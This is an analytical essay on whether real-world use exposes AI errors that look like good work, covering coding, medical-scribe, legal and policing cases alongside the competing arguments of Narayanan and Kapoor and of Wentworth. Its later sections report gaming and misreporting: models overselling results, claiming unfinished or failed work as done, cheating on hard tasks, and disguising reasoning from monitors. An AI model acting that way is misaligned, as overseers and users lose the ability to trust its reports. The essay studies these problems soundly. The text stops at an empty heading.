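# Whether Downstream Feedback Eventually Exposes Plausible-Looking AI Errors

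## What a plausible-looking error is and how use might expose it

AI systems that write text and code make some mistakes that look like good work, such as a confident answer with a wrong figure, a program that runs but computes the wrong thing, or a report that cites a nonexistent source. People disagree about what happens to these errors after someone accepts the work. Some think the errors are soon exposed, because systems fail, customers complain and opponents in court check the references. Others think many stay hidden or surface only after the damage, because their effects come late, are spread across many people or can't be traced to the AI. How much people need to check an AI's work before using it depends partly on which view is right.

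Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay by the security firm, follows one such error from start to finish. A developer suspected that a new open-source tool contained code stolen from the developer's own project, and ran Vendetect, a Trail of Bits program that detects code copied from one repository to another. Vendetect crashed with a stack trace, the list of function calls that a program prints when it fails. The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for help, and Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function (one that calls itself) central to the repository analysis. The diagnosis looked reasonable, because deep recursion in Python can exhaust the memory available for function calls. Claude submitted a detailed, unhedged description of the bug, along with extensive changes that replaced the recursion with a loop.

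The engineer who had written the function months earlier reviewed Claude's changes. The explanation seemed plausible, and the changes stopped the crash. But they also broke Vendetect, whose output was now empty and whose unit tests (small programs that run parts of the code and compare the results with known answers) failed. The engineer also knew that the function's inputs never let it recurse more than a few times, which was not obvious from the code. A few minutes of debugging the original version showed that the function had no bug. The real cause was that the developer's repository held two files whose names differed only in capitalisation. macOS treats such names as identical by default, so Git, the version-control program that Vendetect relies on, returned an error, and Vendetect correctly passed that error on with a stack trace underneath.

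This error was easy to catch because the reviewer knew the function, tests existed, and an empty output is hard to mistake for a correct one. Had the new loop missed one copied passage in twenty, Vendetect's reports would have looked normal, and a reviewer without good tests could have judged the fix by little except that the crash had stopped. In describing AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for AI-written security fixes, Meta (2025) treats confirming that the crash is gone as one check on a patch and looking for unintended side effects as another.

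### Errors with no error message

A plausible-looking error is a wrong AI output that the person receiving it has no evident reason to doubt. Whether an error looks plausible therefore depends on the person. Claude's patch was plausible to the developer, and to the engineer until the engineer ran it. An obvious failure, such as a program crash, a refusal by the model or an error message, is itself a reason for doubt.

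The pattern is much the same outside software. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) reports that in tests on simulated consultations, 12 of 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine made up information. The wrong drug name doesn't make a note read any differently. Fortune (2025) reported on a citation in an expert report for Anthropic, which music publishers were suing over copyright. The citation had the correct link, volume, page numbers and year for a real article, but Claude had got the author and title wrong.

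In automated program repair, a "plausible" patch is one that compiles and passes every available test, whether or not it is correct. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, calls a system "fail-plausible" when it turns an internal fault into fluent false output. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent, a language model that carries out scheduled jobs with little supervision. A logging bug once saved a web server's error page in place of the day's news signals, and the model wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face and delivered it as a routine digest. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure visible if the user reacts to it and invisible if the user carries on.

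Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much a missing error message affects whether AI agents notice a fault. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, while Kraishan tampered with one tool call per run. Loud faults, such as a timeout or a missing tool, came with an explicit error. The quiet fault returned a value of the right type and shape but with the wrong content, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with the quiet one. The second figure overstates how well they detected quiet faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had changed nothing. Instructing the agents to check every tool result made no measurable difference.

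### What comes back from use

Downstream feedback is any signal that arises after someone has accepted an output and put it to use, such as a failed system, a complaint, a lawsuit or a lost customer. Exposure happens when someone able to act recognises the output as wrong. The detection lag is the time between the use of a wrong output and its exposure. The engineer caught the Vendetect error in review, before anyone had adopted the patch, so by these definitions it produced no downstream feedback.

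The signals come through several channels. Tests run software on inputs with known answers, and a test suite that keeps running after a change goes live can catch errors that reviewers missed. Monitoring tools check a running system for problems such as error codes or slow responses, although *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes "silent failures" in which an agent leaves its task unfinished and triggers neither. Users can correct the AI, rate its answer or complain. Customers can withhold payment or go elsewhere, which gives the supplier a reason to find out why. In court, the opposing side has a strong motive to check every claim, and in the music publishers' case Anthropic's lawyers eventually acknowledged the false citation in a filing.

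### Five steps from error to correction

Each of these channels corrects an error only if five steps succeed, and any of them can fail. The error must have a consequence, someone must observe the consequence, they must recognise that an error caused it, they must trace the error to its source, and someone with the power and motive to correct it must do so.

An error has a consequence if something would have gone differently had the output been correct, and a security hole may have no consequence for a long time. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) had seven agent frameworks write or repair security-sensitive Python code, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Among 1,030 valid runs, they confirmed 170 patches that passed the available functional checks but still contained a vulnerability. One task involved code that built a system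 command from external input, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. The patch added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. It produced the expected result in the tests because they used harmless text, and it would do the same for ordinary users until somebody sent an attack. Current models may well leave fewer such holes, but any that remain are just as hard to notice in ordinary use.

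Observation failed for much of the traffic to New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered questions about business rules and, later, city services. In July and August 2025 it received more than 2,200 questions and 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, of which 50 were negative, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The agency that ran the chatbot put negative feedback at around 2.25% of all responses. The Comptroller put it at 71% of ratings and objected that the agency was counting everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is an error rate, because about 97% of questions received no rating, people who rate answers are probably not typical, and a shopkeeper who followed a wrong answer without consequences had nothing to report.

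Sometimes plenty of feedback arrives but nobody recognises the error. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls this the wrong decision. People who enjoy agreement give it a thumbs-up, so the ratings favoured the flawed update. OpenAI suspected that a new training signal built from such ratings had helped to cause the problem. Full-scale use exposed it quickly. The rollout finished on a Friday, by Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the old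 version.

Attribution, the tracing of a fault to a particular AI output or system, depends heavily on what records people keep, and it can fail even when everyone agrees that a statement is false. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave a safety advisory group a report on the risk of letting supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match in Birmingham. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the Home Affairs Committee of British members of parliament, recounts the chief constable's explanations. On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. Within days he wrote to confirm that the source was Microsoft Copilot,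 an AI assistant. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that a police interviewee had meanwhile told the inspectorate the same thing. The source mattered beyond the one false match, because the committee also saw evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query.

An exposed error gets corrected only if someone is both able and willing to correct it. In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's MyCity chatbot and found it telling businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips or refuse cash, both of which are illegal. A week later, the city was keeping the bot online with more prominent warnings (The Markup, 2024), and it later improved some of the answers. It took the bot down in February 2026, nearly two years after the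 exposure, under a new mayor who was looking for budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of the mayor's transition team had read the earlier reporting and proposed cutting the bot to save money. The reporting therefore contributed to the removal, but the city removed the bot only when it had a budget gap to close.

### Instances, classes and timing

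An error class is a kind of error that recurs across many outputs. Exposing one instance may do nothing about the class. When Anthropic's lawyers acknowledged a false citation, they dealt with that citation but not with language models' tendency to produce others. Wu met the same problem in a personal-assistant system, which over eight weeks had 22 documented incidents in which something went wrong while every automated indicator looked healthy. Wu first sorted the incidents by the job that had failed, but gave that up because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Scanning all the code for the faulty pattern protected every place where it occurred, while repairing one file protected only that file. In a review of 15 of the incidents, the system's automated rules had prevented none, but rules added afterwards blocked a repeat in 87% of cases.

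Sometimes an error is hard to recognise from a single instance and becomes recognisable only when many instances are seen together. In March and April 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work worse for some users. Each change affected different users at different times, and according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty with three other bugs the previous summer. One of the 2026 changes passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and trial use by the company's own staff, despite containing a bug that made the model lose its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. Users who encountered the bug saw an assistant that forgot things, which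 is not unusual in itself. Anthropic credits users who sent in reports or posted reproducible examples with making it possible to find the faults.

The other distinction is between finding an error eventually and finding it in time, before the harm is large or irreversible. The harm from a class of errors grows with the lag before exposure. If a system produces *n* wrong outputs a day and the first exposure comes after *L* days, about *n* × *L* wrong outputs are already in use before anyone can act. The Claude Code bug went live on 26 March and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, so affected sessions accumulated for 15 days. Wu's incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and that range includes only failures that someone eventually noticed.

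Whether a delay is tolerable depends on what the output was for. Fifteen days of a forgetful programming assistant is a nuisance that users can mostly repair. But the match in Birmingham took place without the Maccabi supporters on 6 November 2025, and the chief constable confirmed Copilot's part in the report the following January, too late for a correction to let them attend. It is less clear how much the AI's errors contributed to the ban. Cooke points out that the advisory group had already decided on the ban on 16 October, before the report with the invented match existed. But the group's chair intended to rely on that report for a fresh decision on 24 October, and the committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained questionable claims, some from an AI search.

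## The case that feedback exposes errors in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the optimistic view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be large but to take decades. They also expect people to control it with the methods that made earlier technologies safer. They write about AI accidents in general, not plausible-looking errors. But if they are right, an organisation that relies on wrong outputs will usually be harmed, find out why and stop relying on them.

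### Markets, minor tasks and regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." A company that gives a task to an AI system saves labour but takes on the cost of the system's mistakes, such as refunds, repeated work and lost customers. If the mistakes cost more than the labour did, the company has a reason to drop the system or control it better. For control, Narayanan and Kapoor favour audits, monitoring, tight limits on what a system can access, and designs that let people reverse its actions. They don't think control means having a person approve every output, because such approval tends to become a rubber stamp or lose out to cheaper, less safe arrangements.

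They also expect AI systems to earn trust in minor tasks before anyone gives them important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. Some real failures fit this pattern. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Google had apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. The developers missed both problems, which then appeared in uses where little was at stake.

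A robot that steals is easy to notice, though, while a system that misreads one invoice in 200 might go unnoticed and earn trust it doesn't deserve. A good record in minor tasks could mean that a system makes few errors or that people noticed few, and people probably check minor work less carefully. Organisations can also skip the trial stage. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law, as a case of a government moving too quickly.

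Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect markets alone to make AI safe. Customers find it hard to judge whether a product is safe, so a company can cut corners and leave others to suffer the harm. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did so in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, until regulation held them responsible for poor safety. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to do the same for AI, and they recommend that governments protect whistleblowers and require companies to report harmful incidents. Their optimism therefore depends partly on governments following their advice. In a 2025 interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that safety is "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions", but that doesn't establish that anyone will make those interventions.

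### Four self-driving car companies

The essay's main evidence that safety helps companies succeed comes from self-driving cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, has expanded cautiously and has the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was about to shut down when the essay appeared. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as testers, and the company was then facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much Tesla's approach would hurt the company.

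"We think that these correlations are causal," they write. The correlations alone prove little, because a company with better technology would probably crash less and win more business even if nobody punished crashes. They infer a cause from what happened to particular companies. Losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo, and safety problems contributed to the failure of Uber's unit. They describe the role of regulation as small but helpful, which seems to understate it, since a regulator imposed the penalty that hurt Cruise most.

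Four companies, one of them undecided, make a small sample. A larger problem is that a car crash, unlike a plausible-looking error, is obvious to people at the scene, and everyone knows whose software was driving. The comparison is fair evidence that companies suffer for errors once they are exposed and traced, but weak evidence that anyone would expose an error that looks like good work.

### Gradual release

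OpenAI makes a related argument for what it calls iterative deployment. It releases models that are each somewhat more capable than the last, watches what goes wrong in use and applies the lessons to the next one. It was more cautious in 2019, when it withheld the language model GPT-2 because it worried about malicious uses. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration" so that people could learn from weaker systems while the stakes were relatively low.

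OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the main assumption behind this case, which is that AI improves step by step. Developers can then make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead jumped suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers would learn little from the earlier systems and should treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power justifies. Some faults do seem to appear only in real-world use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, recalls a parking lot where idle Waymo cars began honking at one another in the middle of the night.

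OpenAI has remained confident in gradual release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that it was the best way to make an AI system safe. In *Ten years*, from December 2025, he called it "one of our best decisions ever" and said that it had become the industry standard. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, ranked it among the most important things OpenAI had figured out, but added that it was not meant as the only safety strategy. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Neither *Our principles* nor *How we think about safety and alignment* gives a count of errors that release exposed and testing would have missed.

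The strategy also depends on how quickly errors surface. If a company releases a new model every four months and an error takes a year to surface, three later models are already in use when the company learns of it. What the company learns must also apply to later models. OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and says it may confine some future systems to controlled settings or trusted users. In 2023 it had already said it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

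### The argument from volume

Another advantage of wide release is that one discovery can lead to a fix for every user. When someone exposes an accountant's mistake, one accountant learns from it. A popular AI model may make the same kind of mistake for thousands of customers, but once someone recognises it, the supplier can change the model for all of them.

The arithmetic looks favourable. Suppose each wrong output in a class has a probability *p* of leading someone to recognise the error and get it to the supplier's attention. If the outputs are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong outputs exposes the class is

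1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is one in 100,000, the chance that someone catches the error is about 63% after 100,000 wrong outputs and over 99% after 500,000. With enough wrong outputs, this class of error will almost certainly come to light even if nearly every user misses it.

The closest real case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update, whose fault became clear after two days of full-scale use. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. None of OpenAI's pre-release checks specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the effect. Restoring the old version for everyone took about another 24 hours. Nobody could correct a whole profession of human advisers in a few days. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release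 process, which should help catch the same class of error in later models.

Higher volume shortens the detection lag, but it doesn't reduce the number of people who receive a wrong answer first. If each wrong output has probability *p* of exposing its class of error, an average of 1/*p* wrong outputs go out before the class is exposed. With *p* at one in 100,000, that is 100,000 wrong outputs, whether they take a day or ten years to accumulate. When the consequences are slow to appear, higher volume makes things worse, because more wrong answers go into use on each day of the wait.

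The argument also needs *p* to be above zero. If users can't tell that an answer is wrong, adding more users won't help, and users who share a misconception will tend to miss the same error. A single report may not be enough either, because the supplier has to distinguish it from routine complaints, as Anthropic struggled to do with early complaints about Claude Code. Finally, "fixed everywhere" covers only future outputs from a model that the supplier runs itself. A fix doesn't reach copies of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on other people's computers, or correct the contracts and medical notes that already contain the error.

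### Why liability should make developers look for errors

A developer that hears about an error could still ignore it. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is supposed to make that expensive. Suppose an error class would cause $10 million of harm, and its developer has an 80% chance of having to pay. Preventing the harm is then worth up to $8 million to the developer, which gives it a reason to search for the error before anyone is harmed, even if regulators don't know where to look. The incentive depends as much on attribution as on the size of the harm. If victims can rarely prove that the AI caused their losses, and the chance of paying is only 2%, prevention is worth at most $200,000.

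The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, whose framework Narayanan and Kapoor adopt, distinguish approaches that act before a technology causes harm from those that act afterwards. They argue that the first kind, such as precaution, suits AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify in advance. They think liability works better, but the cause of a harm can be uncertain, and liability may discourage useful development. Liability could even discourage a company from looking for errors if the company fears that its findings will help someone sue it.

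Liability is only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They prefer an approach centred on resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. But in a 2025 follow-up in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they list malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that stop doctors from using AI irresponsibly. AI developers also face legal claims. Fortune (2026) reports that several lawsuits against OpenAI allege negligence and make other product liability claims, though the lawsuits may not lead to a judgment, let alone a change in how the company tests its products.

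### The argument in premises

Put together, the optimistic case needs something like the following premises.

1. Error classes that do serious harm have consequences that people can observe. This is empirical, and probably varies a lot between kinds of work.
2. Some of those people recognise that an AI output was wrong and tell someone who can act. This is empirical.
3. If each wrong output has even a small chance of leading to such a report, widespread use makes a report almost certain. This is arithmetic, provided that the chances are independent.
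4. The supplier can then correct the whole class for every user. This is an empirical claim about engineering.
5. A company that must pay for its errors will look for them and correct them, as long as that costs less than paying. This is economic theory, and follows if companies try to maximise profit.
6. Customers, courts and regulators do make companies pay. This is empirical.
7. Organisations adopt AI for consequential tasks slowly enough for minor uses to expose its errors first. This is empirical.

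If all seven premises hold, feedback will expose most classes of seriously harmful error before they do most of their damage. Whether the empirical premises hold can depend on the kind of work, so the argument can succeed for some kinds and fail for others.

### The concession about social media

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer a counterexample: the AI algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Critics blame these algorithms for many social ills. Companies arguably gave safety too little weight, and competition from TikTok pushed them to rely on recommendations even more. Narayanan and Kapoor write that market forces were arguably not enough to align the companies' revenues with the benefit to society, and that regulators were slow to act.

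Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why transport went better than social media. When a vehicle causes harm, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Attributing harm to social media is "extremely hard", and researchers still dispute what harm the algorithms do. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety to be the manufacturer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that some uses of AI will turn out like transport and others like social media.

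This is a significant concession. Social media had enormous numbers of users, but that did not settle what the algorithms were doing to them. Much of the advice and analysis people get from language models seems closer to social media than to cars in this respect. If someone follows mediocre financial advice from a chatbot and retires with less money, no single event like a car crash reveals the error. In their 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer about the role of resilience in dealing with diffuse risks as well as potential catastrophes.

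Kapoor and Narayanan still held the overall view a year after the original essay. In May 2026, they pointed in *AI as Normal Technology* to computer security, where the internet allowed new kinds of attack, such as worms that spread by themselves. Defenders responded with automated testing, better patching and bug bounties, which are payments to people who report flaws. Feedback worked here as the optimists hope, although Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was not "smooth or painless" and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Attackers also help expose security flaws by exploiting them, but nobody is trying to exploit most wrong answers.

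The same essay gives reason to doubt that regulation will fill the gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They note that the government had yet to take concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though people on both sides of the AI risk debate support all three.

### Have consequential uses grown slowly?

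The argument also depends on how quickly AI is adopted. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. They cited a study in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Use has grown since. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of individuals in the United States were using AI for work or personal purposes in May 2026. The research group Epoch AI says in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) that language models have spread faster than almost any other technology in history.

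Neither figure refutes the remark, because both include people who ask a chatbot for recipes. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating such figures as a refutation. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that doctors mostly use AI for mundane tasks, such as transcribing dictated notes.

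Those medical figures are now two years old. Testing the remark in 2026 would require knowing what share of diagnoses, benefit decisions or legal filings rely on AI output without an independent check, which general adoption figures don't measure. The word "mundane" can also cover tasks where errors have serious consequences, such as medical note-taking. Most of the AI scribes in Ontario's tests recorded the wrong drug, and another doctor may later prescribe from such notes.

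Organisations do have reasons to be cautious about relying on AI agents. In a 2026 paper, Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). A buyer who sees this gap will be slow to trust an agent with important work.

But the 62% figure suggests that AI use can bypass the buyer. Narayanan and Kapoor describe organisations that try out a system and then decide whether to trust it with more. Someone who already uses an AI assistant at home can use it for an important task at work without the organisation making that decision. Copilot's invented football match reached a West Midlands Police report even though, according to the chief constable, the force did not use AI.

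## The case that many errors stay hidden or surface too late

Feedback can correct an AI error only if someone sees that the output was wrong. This is the central point of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, a 2022 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He agrees that people in most technical fields usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and changing it until it works, but he argues that this method fixes only the problems they can see.

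Wentworth was worried about future AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Some of the failures he mentions, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its makers, apply only to those systems. He thought some simpler failures were harder to avoid, and those could also affect ordinary AI work.

### Rewarding work that looks right

In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive worried about bugs offers programmers a bonus for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. Programmers can earn it by fixing bugs or by deleting the code that reports them. The number of messages falls, and the software starts to fail silently. Customers are no better off at first, and later they are probably worse off, because new problems don't show up on the dashboard either.

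Wentworth sees the same incentive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they rated highly. This discourages the errors raters notice, but not the kinds they consistently miss. It may even encourage those, without anyone intending it, when the wrong answer looks better than an honest one.

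The incentive to bluff grows as checking gets harder. If honest effort succeeds at a task 30% of the time and raters catch half of all convincing bluffs, bluffing earns a good rating 50% of the time, so training favours it. If raters had a test that caught 95% of bluffs, bluffing would work only 5% of the time and honest effort would do better.

Users' ratings favoured a fault in the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although it became obvious within days of full release. Experiments offer more direct support. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes attempts to stop models from cheating by monitoring the reasoning they write before answering. When developers also used the monitor's verdicts in training, models could learn to disguise their reasoning and keep cheating. In an Anthropic experiment that Rogero also covers,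 a model that learned to cheat began to deceive people and sabotage safety research. RLHF removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

### Not knowing what to look for

Problems can also stay hidden because nobody thinks to ask about them. Wentworth imagines someone asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. But the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The owner would have learned this by asking the model, and testing whether the generator produces power would not reveal it.

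Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. Lead made engines run more smoothly, which any engine test would have confirmed. It also made people less intelligent and more aggressive, but that took far longer to show. A test that could reveal this harm would have had to run for decades on a large population, and Wentworth points out that the widespread use of leaded petrol was effectively that test.

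One commenter objected that the inventors knew leaded petrol was harmful and sold it for profit. If so, part of the failure lay in the last of the five steps from error to correction, because people who could have acted chose not to. The commenter suggested the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as a better example of unexpected harm. Governments did eventually ban leaded petrol, so the feedback arrived, but far too late. The case also shows how little customer satisfaction can reveal, because drivers could tell that their engines ran well but not what the exhaust was doing to children.

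### Does feedback either work or fail?

Another commenter called Wentworth's argument "structurally invalid" because it assumes that trial and correction either works or fails. RLHF fixes some problems and hides others, and whether that is enough depends on how much correction the situation requires. Someone else added that fields differ by degree in how quick and accurate their feedback is, and that researchers can sometimes restate a hard problem in a form that is easier to test.

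Wentworth replied that companies will fix easily noticed problems anyway. Customers complain, engineers file bug reports and firms hire testers without help from safety researchers. He thought it very unlikely that the outcome for powerful AI would be so close that slightly more correction of this kind would change it. He accepted that this was a substantive claim about probabilities.

The commenters seem right about everyday errors. Wentworth was asking whether humanity survives, which is a yes-or-no question, but a company that uses AI to process invoices benefits from each type of error it finds, even if it never finds the rest. Wentworth also concedes much of the optimists' case by assuming that ordinary business corrects the errors people can easily see.

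Another comment was that trial and correction may eventually reach a solution, but nobody can guarantee that it will do so before a failure does irreversible damage.

The reply closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's view was that competition and law already limit how badly an organisation can perform. A company that becomes too dysfunctional loses customers and closes, and its employees move to healthier ones. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response to Wentworth's essay, describes iteration as difficult but not certain to fail. Wentworth returned to markets in the comments on that response, writing that market pressure can work if a "nontrivial fraction" of downstream consumers can recognise problems. This is close to the optimists' premise that some people will recognise a wrong output and report it, so for ordinary errors the two sides disagree mainly about how many people can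 do that.

### Why the remaining errors may be the hidden ones

If a supplier fixes whatever its customers complain about, the errors they notice will disappear first, and a growing share of the remaining errors will be ones nobody notices. This selection effect doesn't require the AI to be trained to hide errors.

The invented figures below, in errors per million outputs, show how it could work over three versions of a model. A noticeable error is assumed to cost $1 to fix, and a hidden one to do $10 of damage.

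| Version | Noticeable errors | Hidden errors | Total | Hidden share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | $1,900 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 280 | 29% | $1,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 75% | $620 |

The hidden share of errors rises from 10% to 75%, even though the number of hidden errors falls by 40% and the total cost falls by two thirds. A rising hidden share therefore doesn't necessarily mean more harm, but it does make complaints a worse guide to quality. Noticeable errors fall by 98%, and a supplier that relied on complaints could easily assume that hidden errors had fallen just as far.

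Harm can still grow if people use the model more. With ten times as many outputs, version 3 would produce 600 hidden errors and cost $6,200, although people would presumably get more useful work from it too. People may also check less carefully once errors become rare, and miss some they would once have noticed.

The hiding that Wentworth describes would be worse than selection. Suppose that training makes 180 of the noticeable errors that disappear between versions 1 and 3 convincing enough to escape notice, instead of removing them. Version 3 then has 240 hidden errors and 20 noticeable ones. The total is still 74% lower than in version 1, but if use stays the same, the cost rises from $1,900 to $2,420.

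### One heavy user's experience

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks something like this disguising is already happening. His April 2026 post, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, is based mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. His impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it. They oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They did this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard to check with a program.

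In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described the old functions as there for compatibility with earlier code. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

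Other errors followed the same pattern. A model built a set of multi-step questions that gave away one of the intermediate answers, then showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. It named the flaw at once when he asked if there were any issues. Another model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines.

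Greenblatt saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, which cheated in well over half of its attempts at some kinds of very hard task. In one project, a model merged several solutions without making clear that one had scored well by cheating, and he wasted time refining the result. Asking a second AI to review the work helped but didn't solve the problem.

Greenblatt suspects that graders in training rewarded apparent success on tasks they couldn't check well, and that the models learned habits that earned those rewards. If so, this is the incentive Wentworth described. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were carrying out a plan to deceive him.

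The evidence comes mainly from one heavy user, Greenblatt, who often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming to see far fewer of these problems. He often couldn't tell whether a model was misleading him or simply failing. He could report only the errors he found, so we can't tell from his account how many he missed.

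Some other users recognised the pattern. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then claimed the test had already been failing. An employee of an AI company thought Greenblatt's way of working brought out such behaviour more than most uses do, but came away believing it was more common than before. The employee also found it less alarming than deliberate scheming, partly because learned habits are easier to detect and measure.

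### What commercial pressure might fix

Greenblatt takes a position between the two camps. Models that leave work unfinished are bad for business and slow down AI companies' own research, so he expects the problems that are easiest to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated.

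Both forecasts are about tasks that are as hard for the new models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and similarly hard to check, so it wouldn't be enough for a newer model to do well on the old tasks.

Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on problems that are harder to measure, where experts often disagree, no program can verify the answer, and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. He worries most about AI-written safety research.

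One summary in the comments argued that companies mostly fix faults that customers can point to, and customers can't point to an error they haven't recognised. But the commenter doubted that commercial pressure would disappear entirely, because if a new model made all of someone's apps a little better, that person would probably notice, even if they couldn't name a fault in the old ones. This seems plausible for people who use a model every day and can compare it with a rival. That pressure would do little for someone who asks a chatbot once whether to sign a lease.

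Another commenter pointed out that much hard-to-check work is hard to check only at first. After six months, people can see whether the predictions in a strategy memo came true, and AI companies could use the results in training. For other work, such as a conceptual argument that experts disagree about, even two years may not be enough to tell whether it is right.

### What newer models show
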